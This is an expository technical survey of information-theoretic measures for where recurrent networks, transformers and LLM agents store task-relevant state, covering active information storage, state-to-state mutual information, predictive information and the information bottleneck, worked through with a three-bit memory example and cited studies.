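# Measuring where recurrent and agentic models store task-relevant state

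## State, memory and information: the basic terms

A system that acts over time, such as a neural network reading a long document or a software assistant working through a week of tasks, must carry forward some information from what it has already seen, called its state. Some of this state affects what the system does later, while some is stored but never used, such as a fact in a notes file that no later step opens or a pattern in a network's activations that no later layer uses. The two look much alike to an observer who inspects the state, because the information can be recovered in both cases. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers ways to measure how much information a state contains and how closely it is related to the future. Whether these measures can separate state that affects behavior from state that is only stored depends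 on exactly what one computes.

### What counts as state

The state at step t, written M_t, is everything a system carries from the past into that step and can use later. Its physical form differs a good deal between designs.

In a recurrent neural network, the state is a list of numbers called the hidden state, h_t. The network takes its input one item at a time and applies the same function at every step, h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), where x_t is the new input. Earlier inputs can affect later steps only through h_t, which has a fixed length. State-space models, the family that includes Mamba, also work this way, but their update is linear in the state, h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, and their output is C_t h_t. In Mamba these matrices vary with the input, so the network can store some inputs in the state and mostly leave out others.

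A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes two vectors for each token, a "key" and a "value", which later tokens use through the attention mechanism. A running model stores these vectors in a key-value cache. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) treats the transformer as a recurrent network whose state is a matrix with g(t) rows at step t. If g(t) = 1, this is an ordinary recurrent network. If g(t) has a fixed limit, the transformer must discard rows to stay within it, and if there is no limit, the state grows with the text. The keys and values at a position depend on the token's context, so each row is more than a copy of its token. However, *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) notes that each position still adds only a vector of fixed size.

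In practice, the recurrent state and the cache differ in how much they compress. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the recurrent state as a fixed-size summary that can span very long sequences but may lose detail, and the cache as a faithful token-by-token record whose resource use grows until it reaches a set limit. Many recent architectures, including Jamba, combine the two.

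An agent, meaning a language model in a loop with tools and an environment, adds state outside the network. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

The policy π picks an action a_t from the current input, the current goals g_t and whatever the reading function R fetches from memory. The update U then rewrites the memory based on the action, the feedback o_t and any reward r_t. The memory may be text in the model's context, a searchable index of old records, a database or a library of code. U summarises, merges duplicates and deletes as well as appending, so an agent's state can lose information much as a recurrent state does. R also fetches only part of the memory at each step. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates retained state,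 which the memory system preserves, from available state, which the agent can reach through its permitted interfaces and within its retrieval budget. For example, a file on disk may be retained but not available to the agent.

A network's weights are part of the system's state if the system keeps learning during a run. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, include both the current weights and any buffer of stored examples in the state. Weights that stay fixed during a run contain no information about what happened in it.

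Some definitions of memory are narrower. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires that a persistent state be addressable later and stably influence outputs. That is a reasonable requirement for a memory system, but using it as a basis for measurement assumes that memory influences outputs, since a note that never influenced anything would not count as memory. M_t includes everything the system carries, so its influence on outputs can be measured separately.

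### Information in bits

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits; Kumar and colleagues work in nats.)

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

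where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If X is a pair of coin flips and Y is the first of them, I(X;Y) is 1 bit. The quantity is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y,Z) − I(X;Z), is the information Y adds about X when Z is already known. It can exceed I(X;Y). For example, if X and Y are separate fair coin flips and Z records whether they match, then I(X;Y) = 0, but given Z each flip determines the other, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit.

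An experiment can condition on text by holding it fixed. Once a language model has started to write, information about its prompt can be in the text it has produced as well as in its hidden state. If the model generates freely from two prompts, its hidden states may differ only because the texts differ. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) therefore appends the same human-written continuation, which corresponds to Z, to both prompts and compares the hidden states along it. Any remaining difference must come from the prompts.

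A summary T of the past is a sufficient statistic for some later quantity Y if, once T is known, the full past adds no information about Y, so that I(Y; past | T) = 0. For example, if a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next flip lands heads is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). The order of the flips doesn't matter, so the two counts suffice. After 1,000 flips, the number of heads has 1,001 possible values and fits in 10 bits, while the full record takes 1,000 bits. The summary still grows without limit, though slowly. As Kumar and colleagues point out, an agent with bounded memory cannot store the exact average of an endless sequence of flips, because longer sequences have more possible averages.

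Most real summaries fall short of sufficiency, and the shortfall has an exact size. For a state U computed from the past and a target Y,

I(Y; past) = I(Y;U) + I(Y; past | U).

Kumar and colleagues call I(Y;U) the useful information and I(Y; past | U) the absent information. They prove that the absent information equals the extra prediction error, measured in log loss, of the best possible predictor that sees only U. The useful information cannot exceed H(U).

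By the data-processing inequality, if Y depends on V only through M, then I(V;Y) ≤ I(V;M). For a sequence model, this means that an answer computed only from the state contains no more information about an earlier fact than the state does. The condition is easily broken, for example if a user repeats the fact later or the model has a second copy somewhere the experimenter did not look. This is a good reason to include everything the system carries in M_t and to check what later inputs reveal about the fact.

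### A memory of three bits

A memory with three binary slots, K, G and N, illustrates these quantities. At the start of each episode, two independent fair coin flips set K and G, which keep their values until the end. A fresh coin flip sets N at every step. No later input depends on any of the three. When the episode ends, the system must report the value of G, and nothing ever reads K.

The memory at step t is M_t = (K, G, N_t). Its eight possible values are equally likely, so its entropy is 3 bits. M_t determines everything in the next memory M_{t+1} except the new coin flip, which leaves 1 of the 3 bits uncertain, so I(M_t; M_{t+1}) = 2 bits. Mutual information between a component's past and its next value is called active information storage. The final answer has an entropy of 1 bit and the memory determines it, so their mutual information is 1 bit.

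K and G make up the persistent state, the part that an observer could recover from later states. Each contributes one bit to the total of 2 bits, but the total does not show which one the task needs.

These numbers hold across episodes. Within a single episode, K and G are constant and only N varies, so a researcher who took the probabilities from the successive steps of one long run would find an entropy of 1 bit and no overlap between one state and the next. K and G would add no entropy, however important they are. This is a problem for studying agents, where one long run may be most of the available data. The example also assumes the probabilities are known. Estimating them from recorded states gets harder as the state grows.

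### Required, held and used

Required information is what correct later outputs depend on. Held information is what the state contains, and used information is what the system's actual outputs depend on. In the three-bit memory, G is required, held and used, while K is held and persists but is neither required nor used.

One can work out what information a task requires from the task alone, without looking inside any system. In an example from Mehrotra and colleagues, an agent that will later need only the sum of some numbers can keep the sum and discard the numbers. If a later query may require any one of the numbers, the agent cannot discard them.

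A system can fail because it does not hold the information a task requires. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) reports such a case in Mamba. The test sequences paired names with professions from a closed list of 20, in a flagged and an unflagged version. The experimenters took snapshots of the recurrent state after the target entry and trained probes on them. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations. The probes recovered the profession more reliably, and from considerably earlier layers, in the flagged version, and the differences in recoverability corresponded to differences in the model's accuracy. This suggests a fault in storage rather than in readout. A linear probe can miss information that is not linearly encoded, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. But if the profession is missing from the state, the data-processing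 inequality implies that no later layer can recover it from that state.

The opposite failure is to hold the required information without using it. Suppose the three-bit system ignores G and always answers 0, which is correct in half of all episodes. Its memory still has 3 bits of entropy, and still shares 2 bits of information with its next value and 1 bit with the correct answer. But it now shares no information with the system's own answer.

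Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, express this contrast as a ratio. With V for the correct value, they define available information as I(V; hidden state) and used information as I(V; the model's answer). By the data-processing inequality, used information cannot exceed available information. In one of their tests, the prompt assigns a value to one key, gives some filler text, assigns a value to a second key, gives more filler, and then asks for the first key's value. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, often named the wrong candidate. In the trials where it did so, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct value 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

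When a probe recovers the correct value from a model's hidden state but the model answers wrongly, the model's output scores may still contain that value. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1, and let the model give label 0 a score of 0 and label 1 a score of Z − 2. Label 1 then scores −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0, and a probe on the hidden state is right on every error. The scores still determine Z exactly, and that information is lost only when the model picks the higher score.

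Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared the two stages in a late training checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, an open model. On 193 trials that the model got wrong, a decoder with access to the final hidden state did no better than one with access only to the model's scores for the candidate answers (a difference in log loss of −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.179 to 0.162). They acknowledge that this is a weak test, with only 20 training examples per class. Regardless of the result, "used" has no definite meaning until one specifies whether the output is the answer or the scores behind it. The result from Karim and colleagues shows that the right value was in the hidden state when the answer was wrong, but not where between the hidden state and the answer it stopped having an effect.

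A probe and a model can disagree because they may read the final hidden state along different directions. When a model chooses between two answers, its output weights fix the direction, whereas a probe can learn a different one. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B encoded whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the model's outputs expressed it, with a clear gap at step 512 of training. The model began to express the distinction once the two directions aligned.

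If the three-bit system makes a different mistake and answers with K, its memory shares 1 bit with the correct answer and 1 bit with its own answer. Both values are the same as for the system that works.

| What the system answers | Entropy of the memory | Shared by the memory and its next value | Shared by the memory and the correct answer | Shared by the memory and the system's answer | Shared by the correct answer and the system's answer |
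|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| always 0 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| K | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, in animals that have to judge a stimulus. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, proposed intersection information, which measures how much of the information between stimulus and neural response also informs the animal's choice. It cannot exceed the information between stimulus and choice, so it is zero for the system that answers with K. Pica and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which each pair among stimulus, response and choice shares information, but the measure is still zero because the aspect of the response that reflects the stimulus is different from the one that affects the choice.

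Even a positive value shows only a correlation. Suppose G also appears in text that the system rereads before it answers. The slot G would still agree with the answer in every episode, and the first row of the table would stay the same, but erasing the slot would change nothing. Detecting this requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing part of the state and checking whether later outputs change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose a general rule for research on the inner workings of networks. Under this rule, recovering information from a representation establishes that it is present, and selectively removing or changing it is the usual test of whether later computation uses it. Interventions can also mislead. When researchers disable some of a transformer's attention heads, later components partly compensate,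 so a small effect does not prove that the heads were unused.

### Which future

The predictive state is the part of the state that carries information about the future. So far "the future" has meant the final answer, but it could mean the inputs still to come, the outputs the system will produce, or the correct outputs. These definitions give different results for the three-bit memory, which shares no information with future inputs, 1 bit with the correct answer, and either 1 bit or none with the system's own answer. Neither G nor K helps predict future inputs, so nostalgia, which subtracts information about future inputs from information about past inputs, would count both as useless.

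Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from rewards, has a related hierarchy of conditions. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of state: one that suffices to predict the return from each action under optimal behaviour, one that suffices to predict the reward and the next state, and one that suffices to predict the reward and the next observation. If the system updates its state recurrently, the third condition implies the second, which implies the first. The reverse implications do not hold, so a state can be good enough for choosing well and contain little information about the next observation. The reward condition matters in the three-bit example because only the reward for the final answer depends on G, and no future observation does.

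Ni and colleagues warn that a state that never changes predicts its own next value perfectly but contains no information. Mutual information avoids this problem because a constant has no entropy. K still has a related problem, because a random bit that the system copies forward forever adds a full bit to the overlap between successive states even though it has no effect on anything.

When a language model's task is to predict the next token of a given text, two of the futures coincide, because the correct output is the probability distribution of the next input. Information about one is therefore information about the other. The model's own output can still be less accurate than a prediction decoded from its activations. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports experiments with sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose visible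 symbols depend on a hidden condition. The best basis for predicting such a sequence is a belief state, the probabilities of each hidden condition given the symbols so far. Linear probes could read belief states from the models' activations, and for most pairings of process and model, a decoder attached to the activations came closer to the true next-symbol probabilities than the model's final output did.

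When a language model generates text freely, it reads back each token it produces, so information about its future outputs is also information about its future inputs. If the model has settled on the wrong name for a character and will keep using it for pages, its state contains plenty of information about its future inputs but may not contain the correct name.

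## Measures of how much state persists

Two measures quantify how much of a system's state persists from one step to the next. Active information storage does this for a single component, such as a memory slot or a neuron, and state-to-state mutual information does it for the whole state. Both can be computed from a recording of the state without labels or correct answers, so the task affects the result only through its effect on the state.

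### Active information storage

For a component X and a history of k values, Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, define active information storage as

A(k) = I(X_{n−k+1}, …, X_n ; X_{n+1}).

The full measure is the limit of A(k) as k grows, but in practice researchers use a finite k. For a component with b possible values, the measure is at most log₂ b bits, because the entropy of the component's next value cannot exceed that.

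In the three-bit memory, K and G keep their coin flips, and N gets a new one at every step. Knowing the past of K or G removes the whole bit of uncertainty about that slot's next value, so each scores 1 bit. N scores 0. Using longer histories does not change these scores. The system must report G at the end and nothing reads K, but they get the same score because they behave identically from step to step. More data would not separate them, since the definition does not involve the output.

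The usual descriptions of active information storage make this easy to miss. Lizier and colleagues describe it as the stored information that is "actually in use at the next time step", and others describe it as information that predicts the future. K's old value is in use at every step, because the system needs it to write K's new value. But the measure only covers how well a component's past predicts its own next value, which may have nothing to do with the outcome of the task. Conversely, if the task were to report the latest coin flip at every step, the system would need to hold and use N's value, but N would still score 0.

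The measure is an average, and its local form gives a value for each moment:

a(n+1) = log₂ [ p(x_{n+1} | past) / p(x_{n+1}) ].

For K the local value is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, at every step. If K instead flips with probability 0.1 at each step, the local value is 0.85 bits when K keeps its value and −2.32 bits when it flips, for an average of 0.53 bits. A negative value means that the actual next value was less likely given the past than without it. A plot of local values could therefore show when a slot lost its content, but not whether the loss mattered.

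Lizier and colleagues used local values to study cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update by one fixed rule from their own and their neighbours' values. In the automaton known as rule 54, patterns called gliders move across a regular background pattern. After a certain history of 16 values, a cell usually continued the background pattern, and the local storage was 0.66 bits. When a glider arrived after the same history, the local storage was −1.09 bits.

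Cellular automata also show that a component can score highly while other components hold part of the information, so the score does not locate the information. A binary cell on its own can sustain a repeating sequence of at most two steps, but the background in another automaton, rule 110, repeats every seven. The cell's past still predicts its next value because neighbouring cells carry the rest of the information and pass it back. Lizier and colleagues point out that a variable can store information in this sense even if it has no direct effect on itself. A high score for one neuron therefore means that information returns to that neuron, possibly through other neurons.

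### State-to-state mutual information

The whole-state measure, I(M_t; M_{t+1}), includes information that moves between components. In the three-bit memory, the slots are independent and never exchange information, so the whole-state value of 2 bits equals the sum of the separate slots' scores.

In *Quantifying and maximizing the information flux in recurrent neural networks*, Metzner, Yamakou and colleagues (2023) searched for networks that maximise state-to-state information, which ranges from 0 to N bits in a network of N neurons. They used Boltzmann machines, here networks of on/off neurons in which the weighted input to each neuron sets its probability of being on at the next step. The networks had no external input and no task. The search started with all connection weights at zero, made small random changes and kept a change only if the information rose. It also limited every weight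 to less than 5 in absolute value.

Five-neuron networks reached about 4.7 of the possible 5 bits, and all the solutions had the same design. Each neuron had one strong incoming and one strong outgoing connection, so at every step it copied or inverted the value of one neuron, possibly itself. At a connection strength of 5, a copy goes wrong with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.0067, which leaves 0.942 bits per neuron and explains the total of 4.71 bits. A search that rewarded only persistence produced five noisy versions of K. Metzner and colleagues suggest that such a network could serve as a short-term memory, but this would work only if something else wrote useful values into it and read them out.

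In the same design, the five neurons can also form a ring, with each neuron copying the one before it. The ring has the same 4.71 bits of state-to-state information as five neurons that each copy themselves. However, a neuron in the ring has an active information storage of 0 for any history shorter than five steps, because its value takes five steps to return to it. With a history of five steps, the storage rises to about 0.79 bits, which is still below the 0.942 bits of a self-copying neuron because each of the five copies can introduce an error. A researcher who measured single neurons with shorter histories would conclude that the ring stores nothing.

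The whole-state measure is hard to compute for large networks because N binary neurons have 2^N × 2^N possible pairs of successive states. Metzner and colleagues put the limit for direct computation at around ten neurons. For a network of 100, they sampled 100 random subgroups of five neurons and measured each as if it were a separate network. They also tested a substitute that takes less computation, the root-mean-square correlation between the values of neuron pairs at successive steps. As they changed the weights, the correlations and the mutual information within the subgroups mostly rose and fell together. The substitute did not work in five-neuron networks with strong random weights, whose behaviour was nearly deterministic.

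These results support using correlations within subgroups of moderately coupled networks. Metzner and colleagues assume that the subgroups follow the trend of the whole network but could not check this, and the copying networks show how the assumption could fail. A network of 100 neurons that each copy themselves and a network of 100 neurons in a single ring, again with strengths of 5, both have about 94 bits of state-to-state information. A random subgroup of five has 4.71 bits in the first network but only about 0.19 bits on average in the second, because five randomly picked neurons are rarely next to each other in the ring.

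### Conditioning on the input

A component can also appear to store information because its input repeats. Obst, Boedecker and colleagues (2013), in *On active information storage in input-driven systems*, illustrate this with a forwarding unit, whose output is simply its current input. It has no memory. If the input is a series of independent fair coin flips, the unit scores 0, as it should. If each input repeats the last one with probability 0.7, successive outputs also agree 70 percent of the time, and the score with a history of one value is

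0.7 log₂(0.35/0.25) + 0.3 log₂(0.15/0.25) ≈ 0.12 bits.

Their second example is a unit that stores its last output and combines it with the current input by exclusive-or, so the new output is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The unit needs its stored bit to work, but when the inputs are independent coin flips, the outputs are too, and the unit scores 0.

The remedy of Obst and colleagues is to condition on the current input u_{n+1}. The local value becomes

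log₂ [ p(x_{n+1} | past, u_{n+1}) / p(x_{n+1} | u_{n+1}) ],

and its average is the information that the component's past adds once the input is known. For the forwarding unit, the input already determines the output, so the past adds nothing. For the exclusive-or unit, the input alone leaves the output at even odds and the stored bit settles it, which gives 1 bit. Both results hold for either kind of input.

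Longer histories would not bring the original measure to the right values of 0 and 1 in these two examples, although Obst and colleagues write that they would and that the obstacle is the amount of data required. The forwarding unit outputs the input sequence itself, in which only the latest value helps to predict the next, so the score stays at 0.12 bits for a history of any length. With coin-flip inputs, the exclusive-or unit's outputs are independent, so past outputs don't help to predict the next one. Conditioning is therefore necessary in both examples, however much data a researcher has.

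Conditioning on the current input alone is not always enough, because in a network with several layers an input may reach a unit one step late, through another unit. Suppose a unit's output is always the previous input, and inputs repeat with probability 0.7 as before. The unit's own past has no effect on its next value, but the corrected measure still gives 0.10 bits. Conditioning on the previous input as well reduces this to 0.

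| How the unit computes its output | Input | Score with a history of one value | Score after conditioning on the current input |
|---|---|---|---|
| current input | independent | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| current input | repeats with probability 0.7 | 0.12 bits | 0 bits |
| current input exclusive-or last output | independent | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| previous input | repeats with probability 0.7 | 0.12 bits | 0.10 bits |

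This is a serious concern for language models, because text is repetitive and a state that only reflects the latest words will resemble the one before it. But the correction does not separate K from G. No input affects either slot after the episode starts, so each keeps its 1 bit.

### Many episodes or one long run

All of these scores depend on the ensemble, the set of cases the probabilities are computed from. K scores 1 bit across many episodes but 0 when averaged over time within one episode, because K doesn't change during an episode.

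The two results differ by a definite amount. Let E stand for everything that stays constant within an episode but varies between episodes. If E can be read from the state at every step, then

I(M_t; M_{t+1}) = H(E) + I(M_t; M_{t+1} | E).

A time average over one run estimates only the last term, for that run's value of E. In the three-bit memory, H(E) is 2 bits and the last term is 0, so a time average over a single run captures none of the state that persists. The same problem arises when an agent keeps a user's deadline in its notes for a week, so an experimenter has to run the agent many times with different deadlines to measure that storage. Even then, an instruction that is identical in every run will score 0, however much the agent's behaviour depends on it.

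The problem can arise even when the state changes. Metzner and colleagues found that some of their optimised networks repeated one cycle of states for a very long time before jumping to another. These networks visit all states equally often in the long run, but no practical simulation lasts long enough to show it. The researchers therefore calculated the probabilities of successive states directly from the weights, which is possible only for small networks with a known update rule.

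Pooling across components is another way to get enough cases. Lizier and colleagues estimated their probabilities from 10,000 cells over 600 time steps, which is reasonable because all the cells follow the same rule. The slots of the three-bit memory do not all follow the same rule, so pooling them gives the wrong score. With a history of one value, the next value in the pooled data matches the last one five times in six, which gives 0.35 bits per slot, but the true average is 0.67 bits. Neurons in a trained network differ at least as much as these slots, so pooling them is hard to justify.

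A third option is to estimate the probabilities from one set of recordings and average over another. Gohil, Cliff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating measures of information processing during cognitive tasks*, did this with brain scans of 470 people. The short task recordings gave them too little data for reliable probabilities, so they computed local values from each person's task and resting recordings together, then averaged them over one condition at a time. For K, estimating the probabilities from many episodes and averaging over just one gives the full 1 bit, but this still requires the other episodes.

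Gohil and colleagues found that active information storage in frontal and parietal brain regions rose with working memory load. They compared two versions of a task, one with little memory demand and one in which participants had to match each item with the one shown two steps earlier. Because the versions differ in how much participants must remember, the comparison links storage to task demands more closely than a single score could. It does not establish that the items themselves were what persisted in those regions.

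### Storage and performance in networks

The main evidence from artificial networks comes from echo state networks, in which the recurrent connections are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. A small disturbance to the state dies out when the recurrent connections are weak and grows when they are strong. The Lyapunov exponent measures the rate of this decay or growth. It is negative when disturbances die out, positive when they grow, and near zero at the boundary, called the edge of chaos. Boedecker, Obst and colleagues (2012), in *Information processing in echo state networks at the edge of chaos*, found that active information storage peaks close to this boundary and proposed that this explains why such networks perform best there.

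The explanation fits the first of Boedecker and colleagues' two tasks better than the second. They measured 150 recurrent units with a history of two values, in 50 random networks at each setting. In the first task, reproducing earlier inputs, performance peaked very near the boundary, as storage did. The second task was to model a nonlinear function of the last 30 inputs, and its error was lowest, at 0.41, when the exponent was −0.081. As the exponent came closer to zero, storage rose sharply, but so did the error, which reached 142 in one case.

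In *Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos*, Matzner (2017) repeated the experiment and confirmed the peak in storage, but he saw no direct correlation between storage and performance. In his plot of the two, the best results on the nonlinear task ended just before the peak. He also evolved networks by selecting for performance on both kinds of task. The best evolved network reproduced earlier inputs with an error of 0.009, compared with 0.263 for the best random network. The evolved network's exponent was −0.27, well inside the ordered regime.

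A later review, *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* (Obst and Boedecker, 2013), limits the link between storage and performance to this regime and to the rote-memory task. One would expect this, because when the task is to repeat old inputs, much of what a network could keep is also what the task requires, so more persistence tends to help. The nonlinear task requires particular combinations of inputs, which a network can lack even when it retains a great deal. The inputs in these experiments were independent random numbers, so repetition did not inflate the scores. The short history is a weakness, because it misses information that circulates through other units for longer than two steps.

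The evidence is more limited for networks trained in full. In *Dynamical Alignment*, Chen (2025) trained spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, to classify handwritten digits. Chen turned each digit into a trajectory of a chaotic system and fed that to the network. Across six such systems, active information storage correlated strongly with the network's accuracy (r = 0.93). A simpler property of the trajectories, the rate at which they expand or contract in volume, correlated almost as strongly (r = 0.88), and six systems give little basis for choosing between the two measures. Because Chen computed storage on the encoded input rather than the network's state, the score would be the same for any network that received that input, trained or untrained.

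## Information about the past and information about the future

The persistence scores compare a state with its own later values. Another group of measures compares the state with the system's past and future inputs. A state that contains a lot of information about past inputs but little about future ones would seem to hold information the system doesn't need.

### Past, future and predictive information

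Past information is I(M_t; past inputs), and future information is I(M_t; future inputs). Predictive information is the mutual information between past and future inputs. It depends only on the process that generates the inputs, so it is the same for every system that receives them. If the system does not influence its inputs, the data-processing inequality implies that future information cannot exceed either past information or predictive information.

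For the binary input from the last section that repeats its previous value with probability 0.7, the predictive information is the 0.12 bits that each value shares with the next. A system that stores the most recent input has 1 bit of past information and all 0.12 bits of future information. A system that instead stores the second most recent input also has 1 bit of past information, but only 0.02 bits of future information.

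Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, calculate predictive information from entropies. If S(T) is the entropy of T successive inputs, then T inputs provide

S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

bits about the next T′. The entropy of a long sequence grows roughly in proportion to its length, and this proportional part cancels. What remains grows more slowly than T, so as a system observes more, the share of its observations that bears on the future shrinks towards zero.

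The amount of predictive information depends on what there is to learn from the past. Independent flips of a fair coin have none. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has 1 bit, because the only uncertainty is which value came first. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely, a record of 1,000 flips has an entropy of about 726 bits, of which 4.4 bits are information about later flips. For 10,000 flips, the figures are about 7,220 and 6.0 bits. Bialek and colleagues show that, for a process with d unknown parameters, predictive information grows as (d/2) log₂ T, where T is the length of the observed sequence.

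### The best trade between past and future

A system with limited room for its state has to give up some past information, and it can do this in better or worse ways. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, describe the best ones. Applied to prediction, their method looks for the state M that minimises

I(M; past) − β I(M; future).

The number β sets how many more bits of information about the past one will store to gain one more bit about the future. At β = 0, the best solution puts every past in the same state, and as β grows, the solution can distinguish pasts in finer detail. The solutions for all values of β form a curve, the optimal frontier, which gives the most future information possible for each amount of past information.

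The solution has a definite form. The probability of assigning a past x to a state m is proportional to

p(m) exp(−β D[p(future | x) ‖ p(future | m)]),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Pasts that lead to similar predictions therefore tend to share a state, however different they are in other ways.

In the example with repeating inputs, storing the latest input exactly is on the frontier, and so is storing a copy of it with an 11 percent chance of error. The noisy copy has 0.5 bits of past information, half as much as the exact copy, and 0.07 bits of future information, about 60 percent of what is available. Storing the older input is far below the frontier.

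Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, introduced the term nostalgia for memory that does not help with prediction. Their definition covers a single step:

nostalgia = I(s_t; x_t) − I(s_t; x_{t+1}),

where s_t is the state, x_t the current input and x_{t+1} the next one. For a physical system that does not affect its inputs, they proved that nostalgia is proportional to the average work the system dissipates while the input changes from x_t to x_{t+1}.

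A broader definition of nostalgia, past information minus future information, also includes older inputs. The system that stores the older input has only 0.10 bits of nostalgia by the single-step definition, because its state is only weakly related to the current input, but 0.98 bits by the broader one. The rest of the section uses the broader definition because it suits a study of long-term storage better. The system that stores the latest input predicts as well as any system can and still has 0.88 bits of nostalgia, so a positive value alone is not evidence of waste.

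### Memory capacity and predictive capacity

Training a network to remember more can make it worse at predicting. Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, worked this out for networks with the update

x(n+1) = W x(n) + s(n) v,

where s(n) is the input, x(n) is the state, and W and v are fixed weights. With only one unit, W is a single number, and the state is a weighted sum of past inputs in which each input counts W times as much as the one after it.

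For each past or future input, Marzen takes the squared correlation between that input and the best linear estimate of it from the state. Memory capacity is the sum of these values over all past inputs. Predictive capacity is the sum over the next input and all later ones. Neither capacity is measured in bits. Because nearby inputs resemble each other, a single unit can have a memory capacity far above 1.

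In Marzen's first example, the correlation between inputs falls by about 10 percent with each step that separates them. As W goes from 0 towards 1, the memory capacity of a one-unit network rises from 5.5 to 20, while its predictive capacity falls from 4.5 to 0. The best network for prediction has W = 0 and keeps only the latest input, since older inputs don't improve the prediction.

The second example is less extreme. Its correlation function is an equal mixture of a slow and a fast decay, ½e^(−0.1|t|) + ½e^(−|t|), so some memory of older inputs helps. Marzen reports that predictive capacity peaks at about 1.65, when W ≈ 0.8. Using the formula in the paper, the peak is about 1.60, with W nearer 0.53. The table gives values calculated from Marzen's definitions.

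| Recurrent weight W | Memory capacity | Predictive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 1.42 |
| 0.53 | 3.8 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 1.44 |
| approaching 1 | 11.1 | 0 |

Wherever the peak lies, the two capacities rise together at first and then diverge. As W approaches 1, the state becomes an average over a very long stretch of the past. Its correlation with any one past input is tiny, but the sum over so many inputs is large. Its correlation with future inputs is just as small and fades within a few dozen steps.

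Predictive capacity also has an upper limit set by the input alone, whereas memory capacity can keep growing as a network gains units. Researchers tested the rote memory of the last section's echo state networks on independent random inputs. No state can contain information about the future of such inputs, so a high score on that test is no evidence that a network would predict well.

### Why a deterministic state needs noise

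Unlike Marzen's capacities, past information in bits is often infinite. The past inputs to a deterministic network completely determine its state, so past information equals the entropy of the state. If the state consists of continuous numbers, only the computer's numerical precision limits that entropy.

Marzen's one-unit network illustrates this when W and v are both ½ and the inputs are fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. The state is then a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the past inputs, most recent first. The single unit holds the whole history, although no practical readout could use the later digits.

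Adding random noise to the state before measuring it makes the past information finite, because the noise hides the later digits. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, this state has about 4.6 bits of past information, and halving the standard deviation adds about 1 bit. Future information is finite without added noise as long as the predictive information is finite.

The resulting number depends on both the state and the noise, so the number of bits a network holds about its past means little unless the noise level is also given. It also depends on the scale of the state. If every value in the state were ten times larger and the output weights ten times smaller, the network would produce the same outputs, but under the same noise it would appear to hold 3.3 bits more per unit. Activation functions that keep values between −1 and 1 reduce this effect but don't remove it, because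 a network can still store something important in small differences between values.

### Recurrent networks and the optimal frontier

In an early experiment, Dong, Oktay and colleagues (2019) used noise in this way to test whether trained networks store more than they need. *On Predictive Information in RNNs* describes how they trained networks to predict the motion of a Brownian harmonic oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a damped spring under random kicks. The oscillator's current position and velocity contain all the information the past can provide about its future. All the variables are jointly Gaussian, so the optimal frontier has an exact formula. According to Dong and colleagues, earlier experiments with the same motion found that neurons in the salamander retina come close to this frontier.

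They compared a plain recurrent network with a GRU and an LSTM, two designs whose gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. Each network had 32 units and trained for 20,000 steps on freshly generated sequences, so none could overfit to a small dataset. The researchers added noise only at evaluation in one condition, and during training as well in the other. By varying the noise level, they got a series of points for each network to compare with the frontier.

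Dong and colleagues fed each network sequences of 100 steps and took the state 18 steps before the end. They estimated how much information the noisy state shared with the 18 inputs up to that point and with the 18 that followed. For the future inputs, they used a contrastive method, in which a second network learns to distinguish real pairs of state and future from mismatched ones. Such estimates have a ceiling that depends on the number of samples compared, so they tested the estimators on optimal encodings with known values, and the estimates matched.

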